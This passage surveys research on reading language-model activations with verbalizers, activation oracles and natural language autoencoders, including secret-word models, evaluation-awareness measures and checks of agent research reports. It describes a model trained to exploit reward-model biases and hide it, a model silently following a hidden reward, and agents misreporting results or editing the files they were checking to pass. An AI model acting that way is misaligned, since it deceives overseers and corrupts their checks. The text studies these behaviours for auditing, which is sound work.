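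### Facts in the weights and facts in the activations

A score can be low simply because the target never learned the facts. Li and colleagues ruled this out for the invented version. When prompted with phrases such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", the target supplied the right attribute 50% to 92% of the time, depending on the attribute, while a model without the training never did.

That check shows that the target can produce the fact when prompted for it. The verbalizer, however, received activations from "My name is Gravos Brixuna", and a model doesn't need to recall a favourite drink to process those words. The fact could be in the target's weights but absent from those activations, in which case no verbalizer could read it from them.

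An experiment with a larger set of 200 invented people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute, gives some idea of how much information the target's activations held. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the attributes from the activations, using 160 people for training and 40 for testing. The probe was right 18% to 38% of the time, while a random guess among ten values would be right 10% of the time. The target correctly answered 78% to 97% of direct questions about five of the attributes, but only 20% of those about country. The activations therefore probably held some of the information, but much less than the target could give in its answers. The probe may also have done poorly because 160 people were too few to train it on.

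The zeros for the invented facts are therefore weaker evidence against the verbalizers than they look. They may also be due to vocabulary, since a verbalizer that had not seen the word "Veloria" in training would have to spell it out from the activations alone. The shuffled result is stronger evidence against them. Even if the activations contained no information about France, a reliable verbalizer should have expressed some uncertainty or varied its answers, but LIT gave the stereotyped country 94% of the time.

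### A verbalizer that knows more than its target

Li and colleagues used the larger set again, this time teaching the invented world to the verbalizer as well. They then compared a target that knew this world with an ordinary Llama that didn't. The percentages in the table are averages over the six attributes. The first row comes from the original set of 72 people.

| Target knows the facts | Verbalizer knows the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
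|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 24% | 35% |
| No | Yes | 27% | 37% |

The last row is the most informative because an ordinary Llama has no information about these people. A verbalizer that reported only information from the target would therefore score zero. Instead, the verbalizer recognised the names and answered from its own training.

Li and colleagues also take the second row to mean that a verbalizer may need the same knowledge as its target before it can describe it. The comparison between the rows is weaker evidence than the last row alone. The verbalizer had not seen the 40 people in the second row and had learned only the possible values, but it seems to have studied the people in the third row. Some correct answers in the second row must also be luck, since there were at most ten values to choose from, especially for Patchscopes with its 32 attempts.

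These results all come from models with about 8 billion parameters, and mostly from short factual questions. Larger verbalizers, or ones with broader training, might do better.

### Oracles that recovered what fine-tuning taught

Karvonen and colleagues made that case in *Activation Oracles*, three months after Li and colleagues first published their results. They rebuilt PersonaQA with 100 people and used only the shuffled version. Their oracles were never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. On three open models, the full oracle was about 14% accurate, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35%.

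| | LIT | Activation oracles |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | LatentQA | 64,000 LatentQA examples, 336,000 yes-or-no questions about texts, 600,000 predictions of nearby words |
| Layers used in training | One | Three (one for Claude) |
| Target models | Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B | Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Accuracy on shuffled facts | 3.5% (Llama) | About 14% (open models), 35% (Claude) |
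| Accuracy on invented facts | 0% | Not tested |

The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. LIT's 3.5% is close to the 5% that Karvonen and colleagues found without training. When they trained an oracle for Qwen3-8B only on the LatentQA data, it also did poorly on PersonaQA, and adding the other two kinds of data improved its results greatly. In a separate comparison, they kept the number of examples at 400,000 but used 60% of them for predicting nearby words. Most of the oracle's scores improved, so the variety of the training data seems to matter as well as the amount. The oracles for Claude were an exception and did about equally well whatever mixture they were trained on.

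Text inversion can't easily explain the improvement, even though learning to predict nearby words is practice for it. The input contained only a name, and after shuffling, the name gives no help with the attributes. Lucky guesses are a more serious possibility. Many attribute values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so always guessing one of those values would be right 3% to 5% of the time, but some sports or games may have been more common and so easier to guess. The comparison with an untrained verbalizer doesn't rule out lucky guesses, because an untrained verbalizer may be worse at answering questions. A better control would give the same oracle the activations of the model from before fine-tuning.

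The oracles were still wrong about six times out of seven on the open models. Karvonen and colleagues note that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. The researchers also found that the targets' knowledge was brittle. The targets correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about the people but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets 50%. The oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the targets on the yes-or-no questions.

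Oracles did much better when the target had one secret instead of hundreds of facts. Some targets had learned to treat every user as a man, or every user as a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle identified the gender 97% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

### Whether planted facts are too easy to read

A secret that shapes everything in the training data may leave an unusually obvious mark on the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such marks in 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. The others had learned a secret word, a preference for cats, or a habit of giving bad advice.

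The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the first few words of 10,000 unrelated web texts. At each position, they subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences. They translated the average into words with Patchscopes. They also added it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. For the cake model, the words included "culinary", and when the average was added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something like a baking manual.

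An investigating agent built on GPT-5 received this material and could send five prompts to the two models. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the material did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The differences came from texts that had nothing to do with cakes or secret words, so the fine-tuned models show traces of their training subject even on unrelated text.

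Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always raising the probability of baking-related words. When they removed the average difference from the models' activations, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning documents in all three models they tested, and better on ordinary text in two of them.

The objection is strong against tests of what a model's fine-tuning was about or which single word it is hiding, but weaker against PersonaQA. An oracle can't use a constant lean towards biographies, or even towards France, to work out that Mohammad Aziz comes from France and someone else from Italy. The agent's grades fit this distinction. A passing grade on a false-facts model required only the topic, and just 30% of all models got one of the top two grades, which for false facts required naming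 specific ones. A constant trace may therefore explain much of the 97% for gender, but it probably explains little of the 14% for PersonaQA.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the trace. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts made a large difference, and with equal amounts the agents no longer passed on average. But one of the three models also learned the false facts less well, so an evaluator who dilutes the training data has to check again what the target knows. Dilution also doesn't always hide the subject. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models on half bad advice and half ordinary chat, and both their oracle and the method of Minder and colleagues could still, on average, identify the kind of advice. The secret-gender and Taboo models in their tests were trained on 90% ordinary chat, so the traces there should have been fainter than in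 models trained without it.

Researchers plant even the diluted secrets. Tools that find planted secrets may add nothing when used to explain ordinary behaviour, as happened in the tests with CHIVE's claims about Gemma.

### Hidden words in 2026

Two later studies trained their own Taboo models. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They collected activations when the model gave a hint, refused to reveal the word, wrote uninformative text, thought about the word without revealing it, or answered an unrelated request.

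Hints are a poor test of whether an oracle reads the secret word, because an oracle that recovers a hint about a light in the night sky can guess "moon" as any player would. The unrelated requests are more informative. For models trained only on cooperative Taboo games, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the exact word 94% of the time, averaged over the five situations. If the situations count equally, the rate on unrelated requests must have been at least 70%, since a lower rate would pull the average below 94% even with perfect scores in the other four. A rate that high is expected if narrow training leaves a constant trace, and it makes the 94% hard to compare with the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported for models with more diluted training.

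Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on activations from the model it would inspect made it less accurate. An oracle trained on a model with the same secret word as its target was right only 35% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on a model with a different secret word. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model had much more trouble with "leaf" than with "moon", even when a single target was hiding both.

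A probe could still identify the word from the oracle's own internal activations, and undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers made it more likely to output the word. A plausible explanation is that the trace of "leaf" was present throughout the oracle's training but was never the answer to any question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. A failed reading can thus come from the verbalizer's training, and an evaluator who plants a fact shouldn't rely only on an oracle trained on that same target. Every oracle did worse on models that had learned to refuse questions about their word, and the oracles differed less on those models.

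Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, addressed text inversion directly by making three Taboo versions of each of four open models, with "moon", "ship" or "snow" as the secret word. All three versions processed the same request for the secret, and the request contained none of these words. A natural language autoencoder, trained only on the original model, then described the activations at every token. Its descriptions included the version's own word at 12% to 25% of the tokens and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Because the text was identical, the difference must come from what fine-tuning did to the models. That difference could still come from a constant trace, which this comparison isn't designed to exclude.

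### Building the test

It's worth using all three versions of PersonaQA because each has a different use. The stereotyped version shows whether the verbalizer can answer in the required format. The shuffled version is the main test because it uses familiar words, but guesses based on names will be wrong. The invented version almost eliminates lucky guesses, so a success there would be very convincing, but a score of zero is ambiguous. Even its successes need checking by hand, since Li and colleagues found that one apparent success for Patchscopes on Ministral was only the answer appearing inside a longer word.

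The comparison between versions of the same model can be added to PersonaQA by making two shuffles. One target learns that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, and a second target learns that he comes from Brazil. The evaluator runs both on the same sentence and calculates

dependence = rate of naming the target's own fact − rate of naming the other target's fact

A verbalizer that answers "Pakistan" for both targets gets no credit, and one that guesses popular countries scores equally well against both targets' lists. Constant traces should also cancel out, because both targets learned about the same countries in the same proportions. Suppose a verbalizer names the target's own country for 20 of 100 people and the other target's country for 6. The difference of 14 percentage points depends on what the target learned.

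The evaluator then has to check that the target's activations contain the invented facts. Asking the target directly, in more than one format, shows whether it learned them, and a probe gives a rough idea of whether they are present in the activations. Choosing an input that makes the target use the fact would also help. Li and colleagues tried something like this by giving the target a person's attributes and stopping at "Their name is". A verbalizer that had learned a different set of attributes recovered part of the name from the last layers in up to 14% of cases, but never the full name. By then the target was about to write the first name, and Li and colleagues suggest that translating its activations into its likely next words might be a better way to recover it.

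The reverse check uses a verbalizer trained on the invented facts and a target that wasn't. Every correct answer then credits the target with knowledge it doesn't have. This check requires an extra round of training, but it measures how often the verbalizer attributes its own knowledge to the target, which is the error that matters most to an auditor.

The questions also need careful wording. When Li and colleagues gave LIT the activations for a text about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin and suggested in the question that the currency must be the shekel, LIT answered that it was.

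*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes splitting the work between two models so that the question can't shape how the activation is read. One model turns the activation into text without access to the question, and another answers the question from that text alone. An evaluator can then check whether the text contains the answer. But the first model learns to rebuild the target's input, so for Mohammad Aziz it might produce little more than his name, and the second model could then guess Pakistan.

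## What it proves when activations can be rebuilt from their explanation

An auditor studying an ordinary model has no known right answer to compare an explanation with, unlike an evaluator who has planted a fact in a model. Natural language autoencoders can be checked without a known answer, by measuring how closely their second model rebuilds an activation from the verbalizer's description.

### From activation to text and back

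Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build both models, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, from copies of the target. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which a single activation from a middle or late layer replaces a token's embedding, and it generates four or five short snippets about that activation. The reconstructor, which lacks the target's later layers, processes the snippets. A learned transformation then turns the reconstructor's own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

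If h is the original activation, z the explanation and AR(z) the reconstructor's guess, training tries to reduce the loss

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers, averaged over many activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with its weights moving a little after each batch to bring its guesses closer. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write explanations that led to small errors.

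The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that guessing h̄ every time gives an error of 0.5, and the reconstructor's error is 0.15. The score is then 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

A fresh copy of the target model has never received an activation in place of a token, so at first it writes nonsense when given one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at random points and lists what a language model might be thinking about there. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. Claude sees only the text, so its lists are guesses about what the activations contain.

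The pair typically scores 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. Full training penalizes explanations that depart from the warm start's style, which keeps them readable. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the score went up.

### What must have passed through the text

The reconstructor's only input is the explanation. If the verbalizer wrote the same text for every activation, the reconstructor could do no better than output the average activation, which would score 0, so the formula in effect includes a blind baseline. A score of 0.7 therefore means that the explanations vary between activations in ways that carry information about them.

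The score doesn't show what the information is about. Activations hold a lot of information about the words the model has just read, so the verbalizer can help the reconstructor by quoting those words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find quotations in the explanations. The verbalizer has fewer than 500 tokens, so it can't copy longer training passages in full, but partial copying is still text inversion. The reconstructor also has a language model's knowledge, so a few words about Korean court history may let it fill in much of what usually goes with that subject.

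The two models could also develop a code in which an odd choice of adjective stands for something unrelated. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled the snippets and translated the text into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly. Removing contradictory statements or compressing the text to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but those changes also remove information.

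*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found much the same with a published autoencoder for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. When an outside model paraphrased an explanation, the rebuilt activation typically moved only 2.1% as far as it did when the explanation was replaced with one from a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. About one paraphrase in twenty moved it more than 25% as far, and nothing in the wording indicated which ones would.

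So most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meanings of the words, but the words can still be false. If a verbalizer names the same wrong king whenever a text concerns a certain dynasty, the reconstructor can learn to associate that name with the dynasty. Translating the explanation into French won't reveal the error, because the translation will name the same king.

### Starting from false statements

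An experiment from August 2026 tested how much reconstruction depends on the explanation being true. The experimenters trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, changing only the lists that Claude wrote for the warm start. For one autoencoder, they asked Claude for false statements related to the passage. Given an announcement of a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

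The rest of the training went ahead as usual. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked the explanations for 1,000 new passages against the text and rated each statement's plausibility, meaning whether it was true of the passage.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | Plausible after warm start | Plausible after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lists | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
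| False lists | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The false start barely changed the final score, but 99.3% of that autoencoder's statements were still implausible at the end. With the ordinary start, training raised the score while the share of plausible statements fell by almost two-thirds.

Part of the reason may be that Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when it invented everything else, and the last word matters a lot for rebuilding the activation. Another autoencoder, warm-started only on the paragraph about the last token, reached 0.67. The false statements were also often close to the passage's subject. For a passage about strength training, the autoencoder warm-started on false explanations described a book on exercise for rehabilitation. A reconstructor can learn which passages usually go with which falsehoods.

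In another version, every list ended with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, and training did remove that sentence from the explanations within the first 100 of 780 steps. Because the sentence never varied, it took up space without carrying any information. Training seems to remove statements that don't help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true.

Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, and Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 makes true statements far more often, though it still makes many false ones. But its FVE, about 0.61, is lower than that of either autoencoder in the table. FVE is therefore a poor way to choose between autoencoders for the truth of their statements.

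### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can score well by identifying the right activation without correctly describing what the activation does. They imagine an explanation with two parts. The first lists apologetic words that the activation responds to, such as "sorry", and the second gives its supposed role of making the model break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, removing the claim about the role, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

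Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and researchers had found a feature for Texas that became active along the way. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature hadn't played the role they attributed to it, the swap would probably have failed. Training an autoencoder doesn't test its explanations in this way.

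Denamganaï compared the two abilities on 40 real conversations. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each candidate explanation, and the test selected the candidate whose rebuilt activation was closest to the real one. It selected the right explanation in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations. When the alternative differed from the right explanation in one claim, it selected the right one 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. This last result comes from 35 conversations, and its margin of error includes 50%.

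One edit replaced "trademark" with "copyright" and changed nothing else. The table gives the average increase in the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one. Before any edit, that angle is about 22 degrees.

| Change to the explanation | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase with every claim kept | 1.78° |
| Explanation of another conversation | 23.86° |

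The reconstructor was more disturbed by a faithful paraphrase than by a false claim in almost the same words.

The 60.2% may understate how informative the explanations are. Denamganaï had to assume that the verbalizer's original explanation was true, but these explanations contain many false claims. Some of the edits must have replaced one false claim with another, and no test could rank those correctly. The activation also came from near the end of the conversation and may not have held a detail like "trademark". Every claim tested was about the conversation, so claims about a model's plans could do better or worse.

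In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) ran a larger test on another Qwen autoencoder, changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. A related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, so the method misses a lot. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the real share would be 7 or 8%, still low. Simple classifiers trained on the activations also had trouble reading specific facts from them, so often the fact was probably not in the activation for the verbalizer to find.

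### Steering with an edited explanation

An explanation can also serve as a tool for changing the model, which gives it a chance to fail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. In one of them, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original). They then added it to the activation at the line break:

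new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. In one, the hunger was "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it did work on Haiku 3.5 with an autoencoder for a different layer.

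The result shows that the reconstructor can turn words into changes that affect the target model's output. It is weaker evidence that the model had been planning to write "rabbit", because pushing any activation towards mice may make the model write about mice. A useful control would apply the same edit to the explanation of an unrelated activation and test whether the resulting difference works equally well.

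In a second experiment, the edit did not contain the desired answer. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at a single token and steered the model with the difference. This increased the share of odd answers more than steering in a random direction did.

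Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief behind the choice. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the added difference works like a new line in the prompt that penalises even numbers. On that reading, the activation affects the answer, but it could hold the task instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs instead of a belief. The behaviour also changed with the size of the reward, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

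### Signs that a model suspects a test

Nobody can directly observe whether a model silently suspects a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to raise or lower that suspicion. For each transcript, they took explanations at 50 random points in Opus 4.6's responses. They counted the transcript as test-aware if a grading model found a sign of awareness in any of these explanations.

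The researchers first compared tests with ordinary use. On 10 of 16 tests, more than 5% of transcripts counted as showing awareness, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, 2 counted as showing awareness, both conversations about designing tests. Next, the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness, and the measure rose and fell accordingly on all six tests they tried. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on every one, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

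All three results go in the predicted direction. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, an activation that tracked artificial-sounding prompts or the format of benchmarks would behave the same way. Some of the explanations fit this alternative quite well. One that counted as aware described a task as consistent with the format of SWE-bench, which any reader who knew the benchmark could have seen from the prompt. For the first and third comparisons, it would help to give a model only the transcript and ask whether the transcript looks like a test.

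Steering suffers less from this weakness because it changes the activations directly, but it has a different one. The researchers computed the added direction from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, so the verbalizer may just have put that direction back into words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the measure as relative, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model is 20% sure of anything. On a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone, the measure was lower than the rate at which Opus openly voiced suspicion. Sampling fifty points from a response of several thousand tokens can easily miss the relevant sentence. More surprisingly, even explanations for tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion didn't mention it.

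### Finding a hidden aim

The autoencoder also did well in an audit of a deliberately misaligned version of Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained this model on documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score responses during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these supposed biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it might add chocolate to a recipe because reward models supposedly score such recipes higher.

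Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out why a model had odd habits. The cause was that the model knew these habits matched documented biases. With an autoencoder that explains activations, agents could find this without seeing any training data. A typical successful agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and found explanations that linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

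The autoencoder raised the success rate of agents with access to all the training data. But agents that could search only the pretraining documents found the invented paper almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help them. It also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

The explanations may have come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than from the target's activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, the model under audit, so its weights also contained information from the invented paper. Li and colleagues found that verbalizers with planted knowledge report it even when the target lacks it, and something similar could happen here. An auditor may not mind, because the copy has this information only if the target does. But the claim that this particular recipe contains chocolate because of reward models could still be a guess.

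Running the same verbalizer on an ordinary Haiku's activations would help settle whether its explanations come from the activations or from prior knowledge. There is already some evidence that the activations matter. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer of the same model included individual biases but not reward models, which is hard to explain if the verbalizer relied only on prior knowledge.

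Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, use an autoencoder trained on the original model, which never learned the secret word. They subtract the original model's activations from those of a fine-tuned Taboo model and verbalize the difference. If both models read the same text, the subtraction should also remove much of the information about the text that their activations share, which makes text inversion less of a problem. The method recovered the secret word for most of the models, and training the autoencoder on such differences improved the results for models it hadn't seen. However, the subtraction would not remove a constant trace left by narrow fine-tuning. In tests with CHIVE on ordinary behaviour that nobody had planted, an autoencoder gave predictors no advantage over the transcript.

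### Better training and better tests

Dingeto proposes changing the target model so that its activations are easier to describe truthfully. The proposal came from experiments with texts made by filling slots in a template, where the correct content of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false words. Because these codes consist of false claims, a paraphrase that keeps the claims would also keep the codes.

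Dingeto did expose the coded statements with a different check, which replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately from the verbalizer. The share of coded statements that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their importance. Anyone who publishes a reconstruction score could also report the score from an independent reconstructor.

The proposed remedy, RECAP, adds small predictors to the target model's training to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial setting, new autoencoders trained on such models produced explanations that gave those facts with almost perfect accuracy, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, a simple classifier could read the chosen content reliably, but the verbalizer's explanations gave it correctly only 44–46% of the time. RECAP also requires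 someone to choose the facts in advance, so it can't be expected to reveal an aim that nobody thought of.

Bazzani and Mossing change the autoencoder, not the target. Their autoencoder receives activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. In a short final phase of training, a judge rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. This version did better than the basic one on most of their tests and made more accurate claims about the text. When they applied the judge's reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. The judge can check only claims about the text, which readers need the least help with.

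In their tests, every score improved over the first 100 steps of the autoencoder's training. After that, the explanations became worse at indicating the period of a book or a plausible method for a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more helpful to the reconstructor may crowd out this information. For Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that explanations grew more informative as the reconstruction score rose, but some of the gains were small.

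In one of the new tests, a judge has to tell from the explanation alone whether a marked answer influenced Qwen3-8B, which the text doesn't reveal. The model is given 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If it gets the last question wrong, the experimenters remove the mark and ask again to find out whether the mark had influenced it. The judge's scores stopped improving after the first 100 steps, and none of the changes to the autoencoder helped much. Activations may hold little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

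Šekrst and Geld want the explanations themselves to be tested in this way. They would have users report the part of an explanation that identifies an activation separately from the part that describes its role, and require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. To check a claim about the role, a user would edit it and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the user can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true.

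Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already advise users to treat explanations as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. They did this when Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator that returned 492 and reported the correct answer, 491. The explanations suggested that the model had computed the answer beforehand, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this. Šekrst and Geld object that such confirmation is hardest to get for hidden aims and strategic deception, where auditors most need it.

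Lindsey, who also co-wrote the autoencoder paper, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that translating activations into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic uses such tools as the basis for monitors it runs in production. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

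## Checking explanations claim by claim

Often an evaluator has one explanation of one artifact and can't build an altered version for comparison. The artifact may be a finished experiment, or a large model that nobody will retrain just for a test. The evaluator can still look for evidence for each claim in the explanation. This mainly tests whether the claims are true, but if someone who hadn't seen the artifact would probably have said something else, it also tests whether the explanation is grounded in the artifact.

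### Splitting an explanation into claims

Take an invented explanation of the function in the rain script, with the same mistake that Gemma made: "It takes a fraction from `Math.random()`, multiplies it by max, rounds down and adds min. So `randomNum(10, 2)` returns 2 to 9, which the author chose to make the rain look natural." Among its claims are these four:

| Claim | Evidence in the code | Verdict | Likely guess without the code? |
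|---|---|---|---|
| It calls `Math.random()` | The call itself | True | Yes |
| It multiplies by max alone | The return line | True | No, most people would expect max − min |
| `randomNum(10, 2)` returns at most 9 | The return line, worked through | False | Yes |
| The author wanted natural-looking rain | None | Open | Yes |

Only the second claim is good evidence that the explainer read the code. The first is true, but it would be true of nearly any JavaScript function with this name. The fourth may also be true, so the evaluator should leave it open instead of counting it as an error.

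The last column is just the evaluator's opinion unless someone tests it. The evaluator can test it by asking the explainer about the function several times without showing it the code. This test doesn't require an altered artifact.

### Running the program

Many claims about programs are too loose to test as they stand. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (a 2026 paper) gives the example of a sentence saying that a list should be sorted before merging. A computer can't run that sentence. It can run an assertion, a line of code that stops the program or reports an error if a condition is false, placed just before the merge. For the claim about `randomNum`, the test could be:

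```
for (let i = 0; i < 20; i++) {
  console.assert(randomNum(10, 2) <= 9);
}
```

The function actually returns 2 to 11, so each call has a 2 in 10 chance of returning more than 9. The chance that all 20 calls return 9 or less, leaving the error undetected, is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

*SolidCoder* (2026) automates a similar step to find hidden assumptions in generated code. A language model names an assumption and writes a short script with an assertion. The system then runs the script and records a pass, a failed assertion or a crash. An evaluator who borrows this method should treat crashes separately, since the script may be faulty. It also helps to compare each assertion with the original sentence. If the model had translated "returns 2 to 9" into a check that the result is at least 2, the false claim would have passed.

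Passing on sample inputs doesn't prove that a claim always holds. *Viverra* (2026) uses a stronger check. It runs a model checker, a tool that searches through a program's possible executions, to look for violations of each assertion up to a fixed bound. Some of its verdicts hold only if other assertions are also true, so the evaluator has to check those too. Even a complete proof wouldn't show whether the explainer had worked the claim out from the code or guessed it.

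### Comparing a report with its logs

When an agent runs experiments, an evaluator can compare the agent's report with its code and results. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, an evaluator built on Claude Code that does this for research on the inner workings of models. It reads the plan, the code and the report, reruns the code, and fills in a checklist of yes-or-no questions.

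In one case a research agent had tried to reproduce the circuit for Mary and John. Its report said that the results "strongly supports" the hypothesis. To test the circuit, the agent had divided the circuit's average score by the whole model's:

performance kept = circuit's average score ÷ whole model's score × 100

A circuit that explained the behaviour would keep most of the model's performance. This one kept −4.2%, which MechEvalAgent described as worse than random, so the conclusion didn't follow from the result. A check of whether the agent had done the work would have missed this, because the agent had carried out all five steps of its plan.

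Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent may have remembered the published work. That is plausible, since Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 could both describe this circuit from memory. But the prompts for these replication tasks included the hypothesis, so the agent could have taken its conclusion from the prompt instead.

To see whether someone else would reach the same results, MechEvalAgent has the same model repeat the experiment in a fresh session, with the plan and code but not the report. Otherwise the model might copy the conclusions or work backwards from them. In a study of acronyms, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 and the repeat gave 0.72. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. A human expert who evaluated the same project hadn't noticed. (A repeat by the same model is less reassuring when the model remembers the published result.)

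Across 30 projects, ten of them by human researchers, MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures that human experts found and reported 51 others. Its agreement with the experts was above 80%, but fell to about 45% when it could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. The experts were three of the paper's authors, with one assigned to each project, so agreement with outsiders might be lower. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes justified a pass by editing the files it was checking, and the team had to restrict its access.

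### Numbers from the wrong experiment

In one error that only the human experts caught, the research agent reported a neuron's value of +0.13 as an average over all tasks, when it came from the translation task alone. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond fabrication* that this kind of error is common. They checked 211 numerical results in papers by AI agents against the agents' own files and found the right source for 158. Of the other 53, 47 were real numbers from the wrong place, such as a baseline's score reported for the new method, and only 6 had no source in the files.

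Searching the files for each number is therefore a nearly useless check. When tried, it accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported results. For example, one paper reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, and the search matched it to a step that took 1.57 seconds.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files:

score = shared words ÷ (√(all distinct words in both) × √(words in the paper's context))

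A claim about half-chain entropy, 0.8749, matched an entry labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits` and scored 0.38. An encoder's result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting and scored 0.11, just below the threshold of 0.12. To test how easily a wrong number would have passed, the checker then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751. It certifies the claim only if the original number scores higher than all of them.

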